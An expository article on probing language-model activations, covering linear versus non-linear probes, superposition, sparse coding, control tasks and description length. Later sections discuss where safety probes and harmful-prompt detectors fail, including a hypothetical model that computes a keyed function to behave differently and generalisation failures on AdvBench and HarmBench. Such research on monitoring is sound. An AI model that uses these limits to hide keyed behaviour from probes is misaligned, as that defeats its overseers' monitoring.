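In the best-known case of a concept that seemed to need a non-linear probe, the cause turned out to be the choice of labels. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of the moves so far. To test whether the network keeps track of the board, which it never sees, they trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time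 in every layer, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), while MLP probes had error rates between 1.7% and 4.6% in the deeper layers.

Li and colleagues also trained MLP probes on a copy of the network with random weights, where the error rate stayed at about 26%, so the probes were not computing the board from the moves on their own. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the team took the results as evidence that the network had a non-linear model of the board.

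*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) labelled each piece as "mine" or "yours" from the view of the player about to move, instead of by its colour. Linear probes for these labels were highly accurate by the fourth layer. Garg repeated the comparison of linear and non-linear probes in 2026. On black against white, the linear probe scored 0.745 and the non-linear one 0.892, but on "mine" against "theirs" they scored 0.986 and 0.985.

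The XOR problem explains the difference. Let $a$ be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $b$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A piece is black exactly when $ab = 1$. No linear probe can compute this product from $a$ and $b$, which the network stores separately, so the first linear probes failed where the MLP probes succeeded. The network probably stores ownership rather than color because the rules are the same for both players, so it can use the same calculation on every turn.

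A gap between a linear and a non-linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the model's own concept is non-linear. A linear probe might do as well with a different label, but a researcher has to guess which one. Othello has few candidate labels, while a concept such as honesty could have a great many, and a flexible probe would hide the need to search for a better one. The non-linear representation dilemma arises in the same way, because a flexible enough map can supply structure that the network lacks.

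### Linear storage without linear access

Superposition can prevent a linear probe from reading a concept, even when the label is right and the network stores every concept along a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Nikhil Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, $h = Wz$, where $z$ lists how strongly each concept is active. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers each concept's strength.

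Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show the difference. Let their directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each strength $z_i$ lies between 0 and 1, at most two are above zero at once, and the probe must detect whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. Suppose the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. For an activation $(u, v)$, the linear score $u + v/\sqrt3$ equals $z_1 - z_3$. In the training data, $z_3$ is zero whenever concept 1 is active, so thresholding this score at 0.5 classifies every training example correctly.

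Now concepts 1 and 3 appear together, with $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.6$. The score is 0.3, so the probe misses the concept. If the strengths are uniformly random, accuracy on the new combination is 62.5%, because the probe misses three-quarters of the positive cases.

No other linear probe could classify all the combinations correctly either. It would have to give positive scores to $0.6w_1 + w_2$ and $0.6w_1 + w_3$, and so also to their midpoint, $0.1w_1$. But $0.1w_1$ lies between the zero vector and $0.4w_1$, which both need negative scores, so its score would also have to be negative.

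A non-linear decoder can be right every time. It first finds the two directions the activation lies between, which identifies the active concepts, and then solves two equations for their strengths. For example, the activation $(0.1, 0.87)$ lies between $w_1$ and $w_2$, so $z_3$ is zero, and the equations give $z_1 = 0.6$ and $z_2 = 1$. The method works just as well on pairs of concepts that never occurred together in training.

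Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals with few non-zero entries from few measurements, says when this can work at scale. If at most $k$ out of $n$ concepts are active at once and their directions are suitably random, non-linear methods need on the order of $k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions. Recovering the concepts linearly, with some error allowed, takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

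dimensions, by a bound from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, work this out for a million concepts with 100 active at a time. Non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, with its 4,096 dimensions, would have room for the first but not the second.

These figures leave out constant factors. In the team's simulations, the factor for non-linear recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to 1,840. The figures also depend heavily on $k$. With 10 active concepts instead of 100, the formulas give 115 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 500 for linear, and linear probes would work well. Nobody knows how many concepts a real activation combines. The bound also applies to recovering every concept, and a network might keep the directions of a few important ones relatively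 free of interference.

### Sparse autoencoders and new combinations of concepts

Researchers who want to undo superposition usually train a sparse autoencoder. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of mostly zero feature strengths, and a dictionary $D$ of directions, one per feature, which turns the list back into an activation. The encoder is a single layer and does its work in one pass. Classical sparse coding uses a dictionary too, but it has no encoder. For each activation $h$ it solves a new problem,

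$$\min_z \; \tfrac12 \lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most strengths at zero. A standard algorithm, FISTA, takes a hundred or more small steps to reach the solution.

Statisticians call this approach amortised because training the encoder takes the place of a separate search for each input. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by replacing the search with one pass through the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues expected the gap to widen on new combinations of concepts, because the encoder has adapted to the combinations in its training data, whereas the search starts afresh for each input.

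They tested this on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. The label was whether $z_1$ was above 0.5, as in the three-concept example. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half in the out-of-distribution test. They then trained a logistic classifier on each method's output.

With the true dictionary, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, so the failure of other methods was not inevitable. With a learned dictionary, sparse coding scored 92% for up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. With thousands of concepts, it fell behind the linear probe because the learned directions were no longer right. Sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

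More data helped sparse coding but not the autoencoders. With 100 concepts, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, sparse coding reached 88% on the new combinations from about 1,000 training examples onwards, and the linear probe reached 68%. All the autoencoders scored below the linear probe. As the training data grew, the match between sparse coding's features and the true concepts rose from about 0.5 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. On the same measure, two types of autoencoder levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, and a third got worse.

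Barin-Pacela and colleagues have given two explanations for the autoencoders' failure. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they blame the amortisation gap and report that searching afresh for each input helps substantially, even with an autoencoder's dictionary. In the updated full text, they blame the dictionary. When they kept an autoencoder's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, the match with the true concepts stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The full text's evidence is more direct because this experiment changes one part at a time. One type of autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active, learned good directions with only 100 concepts, but not with 5,000.

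On real models, the differences almost disappear. The team classified texts in eight datasets, using activations from two small models. On Pythia-70M, average accuracy was 92.38% with sparse coding and 92.21% with both the autoencoder and the linear probe. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 95.79% with sparse coding, 94.63% with the autoencoder and 95.62% with the linear probe. These tests were in-distribution, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text. They therefore don't show whether linear probes on real activations fail on new combinations as badly as the theory allows. They suggest that superposition barely reduces a linear probe's in-distribution accuracy for ordinary concepts, such as a reviewer's sentiment or a biography's profession.

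### Bending the boundary or choosing the tokens

The largest gap between linear and non-linear probes on a big model is reported in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *Reasoning Theater* tested how early a probe could predict the final choice between four options made by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. An attention probe, which weights all the tokens so far, was right 87.98% of the time on held-out questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A linear probe on a single token's activation was right 31.85% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected by chance.

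This comparison changes both the form of the probe and the number of tokens it reads. An attention probe reads each token linearly, and its only non-linear part is how it sets the weight of each token. The paper's comparison doesn't include an MLP probe on a single token, which would have shown how much a curved boundary adds, or a linear probe on the average of all the tokens, which would have shown how much comes from seeing more of the text.

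Boppana and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that the answer is unlikely to be readable from every token in a long text, because the model updates its belief at particular tokens, which the attention probe learns to find. They also describe the answer as linearly decodable. Their account fits the design of the probe, so most of the gain probably comes from choosing tokens. The injectivity theorem implies that the last token's activation identifies all the preceding text, so the linear probe's failure shows only that this activation does not contain the answer in a form the probe can read.

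As a control, the team trained the same attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. They conclude that their probe reads out the model's answer rather than solving the questions itself. The control is too weak to show this, because random labels contain nothing that helps on new questions, so even a probe able to solve them would have scored near chance. A better test would give the same probe the activations of an untrained network, as the Othello researchers did.

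The attention probe also worked on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 67.77% without retraining. Part of the drop occurs because DeepSeek-R1 often reaches an answer to these harder questions only late in its reasoning, so there is no decision for the probe to read before then.

### When the model's own output layer fails

Another kind of evidence comes from tasks that a model can perform even though its intermediate activations don't seem to contain the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, directions that make a model carry out a task. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging the activations on prompts with worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, and subtracting the average on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to an activation can make the model name the capital of a new country.

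Nadaf compared this steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to rank possible next tokens. In 10 of the 72 cases studied (12 tasks on each of six models), steering worked but the right answer rarely appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens at any layer. Nadaf then trained an MLP probe on the same activations and tested it on new inputs. The answer counted as readable only if this probe beat a control, an identical probe trained on shuffled answers, by at least 0.05.

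The MLP probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the clearest case, an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had to give the first letter of a word. The correct letter was in the MLP probe's top ten predictions 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the logit lens and 34.6% for the control. In the weakest case, the probe reached only 11.8%.

The control mattered most in the task of naming an object's colour. The MLP probe had the right colour in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time on all six models, but the control did so 88% to 99% of the time. There are so few common colours that a probe can include them all in its top ten without using any information about the object.

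In the other five cases, which include synonyms on Mistral and first letters on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes still could not read the answer. Nadaf takes this to mean that the function vector is an instruction, such as "find the synonym", which later layers carry out. The probes read activations from runs without the vector, in which the model may never have worked out the answer. They may also have failed for lack of data, since each task had fewer than 100 inputs and the synonym of a new word may never have appeared among the training labels.

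Nadaf describes the five recovered answers as non-linearly encoded, but the experiment did not include an ordinary linear probe, which might have found the first letters too. The logit lens is a linear map, but it is fixed by the model and was trained for another purpose. Nadaf also tried a trained correction to it, but this only rescales and shifts each coordinate, so it has much less freedom than a linear probe.

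*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports another large gap that raises the same doubt. On prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", an MLP probe on Gemma-2-2B identified the country 100% of the time, while the logit lens did so 28% of the time. Billa acknowledges that the logit lens measures alignment with one particular projection, not whether a linear probe could read the answer. The model completed only 60.1% of these prompts correctly. Where the probe was right and the model was wrong, either the activations encoded the answer and the model failed to use it, or the probe had itself learned some of the pairings of capitals and countries.

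## Why training rarely finds the perfect decoder

Almost any labelling of texts has a perfect decoder, but someone training a probe has to find it from a limited number of labelled examples. Suppose we label a million texts by coin toss and train a probe on a thousand of them. The probe can memorise those thousand labels, but they give no information about the other 999,000, so its expected accuracy on those is 50%, whatever the probe and the training method.

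Learning becomes possible when the label comes from a limited set $C$ of candidate functions. As Bogdanov and Rosen note in their cryptography survey *Pseudorandom Functions*, on the order of $\log|C|$ random examples contain enough information to predict new cases with 99% accuracy. If coin tosses determine the labels of a million texts, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible labelings, so the number of examples needed is about a million, which is all of the texts. A linear probe with 4,097 parameters of 16 bits each has at most $2^{65{,}552}$ settings, and an MLP probe with 256 hidden units has about $2^{16.8\text{ million}}$. The exponents give worst-case estimates of the number of examples needed, and the linear truth probes described earlier learned to judge statements about cities from only 1,116. But a larger family of probes contains more functions that fit the training data and fail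 elsewhere.

The amount of data can also affect which of two representations looks better. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the input is a string of bits and the label is the parity of a secret subset of them (whether the subset contains an odd number of 1s). One representation is the string itself. The other is a single bit that equals the label except for random errors in, say, 10% of cases.

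A probe on the noisy bit is right 90% of the time from the start and never improves. With the raw string, each example gives one equation about which positions belong to the subset. If the string has 20 bits, accuracy is about 50% after ten examples, 75% after 19 independent ones, and 100% after 20 independent ones. A random set of 30 examples includes 20 independent ones 99.9% of the time. These accuracies assume a learning method that is designed for parity labels and solves the equations exactly. An ordinary probe isn't designed for parity and may need far more data.

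Whitney and colleagues therefore recommend fixing an acceptable loss $\varepsilon$ in advance and asking how many examples a given training method needs to reach it. They call this number the $\varepsilon$ sample complexity.

### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information leaves out both the data and the computation that a decoder needs. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define an alternative, V-information, that depends on who is reading. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of probes, such as all linear probes, that includes probes that ignore the activation and always give the same probabilities. For an activation $X$ and a label $Y$,

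$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in the family can approach, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can approach without seeing the activation. The difference, called V-information, is how much the activation helps this family predict the label, in bits. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

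V-information can rise from one layer to the next, as in the product example from the previous section, where the label records whether two features $a$ and $b$ agree. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can do no better than predict a probability of 0.5 every time, so the usable information is zero for linear probes, but it is one bit for MLP probes. If the network's next layer computes $ab$ and writes it to a free direction of the residual stream, a linear probe can read the label there, and its usable information rises to one bit.

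The Shannon information was one bit from the start, because processing cannot add any. Xu and colleagues compare this with decrypting a message. The plain text contains no more Shannon information than the encrypted text, but people find it much easier to use.

V-information describes the best probe in a family, while training has to choose one from $N$ examples. Xu and colleagues bound the difference between the true value and the estimate $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$ from those examples. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

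$$\big|I_{\mathcal V} - \hat I_{\mathcal V}\big| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak R_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $B$ is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities and $\mathfrak R_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. Both terms usually shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. A more flexible family has a larger $\mathfrak R_N$. An MLP probe may have more usable information available than a linear one, but it needs more examples before its training score is a reliable guide to that amount.

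### A probe that does the computation itself

An MLP probe trained on enough data can work out an answer that the network has not yet computed. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, observed this in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use. Each of its tokens holds 16 consecutive measurements. Before the first layer, the embedding only applies a linear map to these 16 numbers and adds a vector for the token's position.

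Kim and Kim sorted the tokens into four equal groups by the variance of their measurements and trained probes to predict the group, so guessing would score 25%. They did the same for the roughness of the series and for how evenly its power is spread over frequencies. All three properties depend on squares or products of the measurements, which a linear probe cannot compute. At the embedding, linear probes scored about 30% to 42% across four datasets, while MLP probes with 128 hidden units scored 91% to 99%.

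At that point the network has only applied a linear map to its input. Kim and Kim conclude that the MLP probe itself reverses this map, recovers the measurements and applies the variance formula. The network makes the variance linearly readable only later. On one dataset, the linear probe's accuracy on variance was 39% at the embedding, 49% after the first attention module and 84% after the first MLP. The MLP probe stayed at about 99% throughout, so its scores can't be used to locate the computation in the network. On another dataset, the linear probes gained only 3 to 5 points at the first MLP.

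Kim and Kim prefer linear probes for PatchTST because it produces its forecast with a linear map, which can use only linearly decodable information. This reason is weaker for the middle layers of a language model, where the next component is often an MLP that can compute non-linear functions. Recovering 16 numbers from an embedding is also much easier than working out from a statement's words whether it is true. A probe on a language model is more likely to do simple work itself, such as mapping a word to its usual label.

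### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured a probe's capacity to memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model built on recurrent networks, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every context. If "run" was given the adjective tag, every "run" counted as an adjective. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, which still applies when the word appears in a new sentence.

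| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. It could have reached most of its score on parts of speech by memorising words, though the experiment doesn't prove that it did. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy and raised selectivity considerably. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, the usual way to restrain an MLP probe, did not raise it, and selectivity was 4.1 with 40% dropout.

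The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, though the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately, then combined them. If so, the ability to combine features, which a probe needs to compute products such as $ab$, led it to a rule that fails on company names.

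MLP probes did better than linear ones on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The best MLP probe scored 92.8%, while a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang chose both probes' settings with selectivity in mind, so the remaining gap may reflect information that the bilinear probe cannot decode.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) repeated the comparison on 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B. Linear probes were again more selective on average. For grammatical endings, such as past tense or plural, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. For a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", it was close to zero, even though linear probes on English scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers. The near-zero selectivity is hard to interpret because the base form follows almost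 entirely from the word itself. The real task is therefore nearly as much a lookup as the control task, so subtracting the control score from the real score leaves little.

### Is a probe's capacity a fault?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high probe score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. A probe can learn a task only from information in its input, so in their view a probe's success always shows that the representation contains that information.

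Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction also holds in information theory. They compared control tasks with Pimentel and colleagues' baseline, which measures how much an activation adds to a representation of the word without its context. As ways of choosing a probe, the two methods have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and they mostly agreed in experiments.

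Pimentel and several co-authors soon qualified their position. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), they argue against judging a probe by accuracy or simplicity alone. According to Belinkov, they wanted researchers to report how accuracy changes with probe complexity. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes a field divided between researchers who favor minimal probes and those who favor the most expressive ones.

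Whether high capacity is a drawback depends on the probe's purpose. Kim and Kim wanted to know which part of a network computes the variance, so a probe that computed it before the network did was useless to them. A misuse monitor only has to give correct answers, so the drawback for its operator is that choosing the right function from a larger family requires more data.

### Description length

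Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes this cost. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels without any help from the activations. Both then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block, in which a label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits if the probe gave it probability $p$. They retrain after every block. For $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

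$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose a probe guesses the first 100 of 1,000 binary labels, which takes 1 bit per label to encode. If it then gives the right label a probability of about 0.93, each later label takes 0.1 bits, and the total is $100 + 90 = 190$ bits. For a probe that guesses the first 800 labels and then does equally well, the total is $800 + 20 = 820$ bits. Both probes reach the same accuracy, and the difference in code length shows how much harder the second was to train.

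Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech experiment, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers. The training set has about 950,000 labels, which would take roughly 5,100 kilobits to send without a probe. In ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task. The code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits, which separates the two tasks much more clearly. At the embedding layer, where a word has the same vector in every context, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), but the control task still needed the longer code (302 kilobits against 173). Of the ten probe sizes tested at this layer, eight had higher accuracy on the control task, but none had a shorter code for it.

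A second version of the method, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, so training removes hidden units that save fewer bits than they take to send. The part-of-speech probe and the control-task probe both started with 1,000 units in each of their two hidden layers. After training on ELMo's first layer, the part-of-speech probe had 55 and 35 units left, and the control-task probe had 272 and 260. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, the researchers did not have to choose the probe's size in advance.

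The method also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. In another part-of-speech test, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. Random layers preserve enough of the input for a large probe to succeed with two million training examples, but the probe takes longer to learn.

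Whitney and colleagues object that description length depends on the size of the dataset. In the parity example, sending 30 labels takes about 14 bits with the noisy bit and 20 with the raw string. Sending 1,000 labels takes 469 bits with the noisy bit but still 20 with the raw string, because the labels need no further bits once the secret subset is known. They propose surplus description length instead, which adds up the loss over an unlimited stream of examples, counting only the part beyond the uncertainty that no predictor could remove. This removes the dependence on dataset size, but every example still comes from the same source, so a short description doesn't guarantee success on data from a different source.

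### Labels that no efficient training can learn

For some labels, a modest number of examples contains all the necessary information, but extracting it would take an impractical amount of computation. The clearest cases come from cryptography. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced pseudorandom functions in the 1980s in *How to Construct Random Functions*. Such a function $F_s$ is quick to compute for anyone who has its secret key $s$. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish it from a truly random function, even with access to the function's values at any chosen inputs. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography assumes they do.

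If the key has 256 bits, there are at most $2^{256}$ candidate functions, so about 256 random examples contain enough information to predict new values. Bogdanov and Rosen explain why no efficient learner can use that information. Suppose an efficient learner could predict $F_s$ on new inputs. We could give it examples from an unknown source, either $F_s$ or a random function, and test it on a new input. It can do better than guessing only if the source is $F_s$, so we could use its success to tell the two sources apart, which by definition no efficient procedure can do.

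Much simpler functions are also too hard to learn. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt her own messages to get as many pairs of encrypted and plain text as she wants, and use them as training examples for decryption. If she could efficiently learn from them to decrypt even slightly better than guessing, she could break the system. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient learner for logical formulas, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits (which resemble simple neural networks) could break the widely used RSA system. The result holds for any kind of hypothesis that is quick to evaluate, so a different kind of probe would not help.

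These are worst-case results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they don't rule out learning practical neural networks, because natural data may have structure that the cryptographic constructions lack. Probes learn the truth of simple statements from about a thousand examples, so truth in those datasets doesn't behave like a pseudorandom function.

The limit does apply to some probes. Suppose the label of each text is $F_s(\text{text})$ and the language model does not depend on the key $s$. By the injectivity theorem, a perfect decoder almost certainly exists. Someone with the key and the activations at every position could build a fast one by recovering the text with SIPIT and then computing $F_s$. But no efficient training method could find a decoder from labelled activations. If one could, anyone could learn $F_s$ efficiently by running the model on labelled texts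 and training a probe on the activations, which is impossible.

The argument fails if the network contains the key. Suppose a model computes $F_s(\text{text})$ in layer 15, writes the result along one direction as 1 or −1, and behaves differently depending on the result. Ordinary labelled examples are enough to train a linear probe on that layer to read the result. This does not contradict the theorem, because someone without the key could not have produced those activations. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that the cryptographic limit also applies to probes because activations are efficiently computable from inputs, but in a model like this one that computation uses the key.

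The limit still holds in the layers before the model first uses the key. After that, we can't tell from the theorem whether a probe will succeed. The model might keep the result in a scrambled form that its later layers can decode and a probe cannot. But if the result determines which of two words comes next, it must be linearly readable at the final layer, because the output layer compares the two words using weighted sums of the normalised activation.

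## How training labels leave the concept undetermined

A probe can also fail when its labels are easy to learn, because more than one property of the text may fit them. Suppose every harmful request in a training set is a question and every harmless one is an instruction. A probe that detects harm gets all the labels right, and so does a probe that detects questions. The form of the sentence is a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. Held-out data from the same source has the same correlation, so we cannot tell from a high in-distribution score which property the probe detects.

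### Two features and one set of labels

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h = (c, 3s)$. The concept value $c$ is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The spurious feature $s$ takes the same two values, but its coordinate is scaled by three. In the training data $s$ always equals $c$, so the only activations are $(1, 3)$ for positive examples and $(-1, -3)$ for negative ones.

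Any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 > 0$ classify both correctly. The maximum-margin probe is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. That distance is 1 for a probe that uses only $c$, 3 for a probe that uses only $s$, and $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, for the weights $(1, 3)$, which is the most any boundary can achieve. The resulting score is

$$h_1 + 3h_2 = c + 9s,$$

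and its sign is always the sign of $s$.

| Test data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| $s = c$, as in training | 100% | 1 |
| $s$ independent of $c$ | 50% | 0.75 |
| $s = -c$ | 0% | 0 |

In all three rows, a probe that used only the first coordinate would be right every time. The AUROC in the middle row is above 0.5 because $c$ still affects the ranking of activations that have the same $s$.

Ordinary training leads to the same weights. Each training example pushes them in the direction $(1, 3)$, so if they start at zero, they are in the ratio 1 to 3 after one step of gradient descent and stay in that ratio. Stopping early, penalising large weights and adding examples from the same source all leave the ratio unchanged. If the network instead wrote $s$ at half the strength of $c$, the score would be $c + 0.25s$ and the probe would never be wrong. So whether the probe succeeds depends on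 the relative strength of the two features, which the person training it usually doesn't know.

A spurious feature can influence a probe even if it matches the concept label on only some of the training examples. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider a maximum-margin probe that uses only the concept's own features and classifies every training example correctly. They prove that if a spurious feature also separates the examples closest to this probe's boundary, the maximum-margin probe over all features gives the spurious feature some weight. Tilting the boundary slightly towards the spurious feature moves it away from the closest examples, and the other examples are far enough away to stay outside the margin. The tilt therefore widens the margin, although it can't improve training accuracy, which is already perfect.

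The tilt also affects amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a concept by deleting it from the activations. Deleting the direction $(1, 3)$ turns the activation $(1, -3)$ into $(1.8, -0.6)$. The concept is still readable from the first coordinate, while the spurious feature $s$ has shrunk to a fifth of its size. If the model's output then changes, the cause may be the change in $s$.

A single training example in which the features disagree would correct the maximum-margin probe. If $(1, -3)$ is added as a positive example, the maximum-margin weights become $(1, 0)$, which ignore $s$. Gradient descent approaches this solution only slowly, so in practice a probe needs more than one such example.

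### Why a more flexible probe does not help

Labeling the training activations by $s$ instead of $c$ gives identical labels, so any training method with the same random seed returns the same probe. On test cases where $c$ and $s$ disagree, the probe's accuracies on $c$ and $s$ add up to 100%, so a method that happens to find $c$ does badly for anyone who wanted $s$. This holds for linear, MLP and all other probes, because the argument depends only on the labels.

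A flexible probe may still learn a simple rule. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, studied networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. They assumed that a linear classifier can separate the training data, and that for every example $x$ the data also contain $-x$ with the opposite label. The two-feature example meets both conditions. They proved that, under some further technical conditions, a network with $m$ hidden units and small enough initial weights converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier with probability at least $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$. With ten hidden units this bound is 99.8%, so an MLP probe of this kind would almost certainly end up with the same 1-to-3 weights as the linear probe.

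The theorem assumes idealised training that continues forever, and Lyu and colleagues show that its result is fragile. Adding three suitably placed points to a dataset can make training converge to a linear classifier that doesn't have the widest margin. Real MLP probes may therefore learn other rules, but the labels still don't make $c$ more likely than the alternatives.

With more features, a more flexible probe can make the ambiguity worse. Ten features with two values each have 1,024 combinations. A linear probe on the ten features has only eleven parameters, so examples of some combinations constrain its answers on the rest. A large enough MLP probe can treat each combination separately, so its training data may leave its answers on most of them undetermined.

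### Probes for malicious prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem in probes that classify prompts as malicious or benign. They studied seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their main probe was a support vector machine (SVM) that read the last token's activation in the final layer. Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one collection of benign prompts. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was consistently above 98%.

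The out-of-distribution tests used probes trained on benign prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. These probes caught between 0% and 43.4% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful requests. The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions with Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% in-distribution, but only 0.4% on AdvBench and 0.5% on HarmBench.

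These percentages depend on the probe's threshold, but a badly placed threshold can't fully explain them, because the same Llama probe flagged 5.4% of the benign prompts in another collection, Dolly. That is more than ten times the share it flagged in either harmful collection. Sentence form may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to detect questions would miss nearly everything in AdvBench.

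In the first of several tests for spurious features, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same data as the probes. The classifiers' in-distribution accuracy was 84% to 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. This shows that a probe could reach its in-distribution score without detecting harm, but not that it does.

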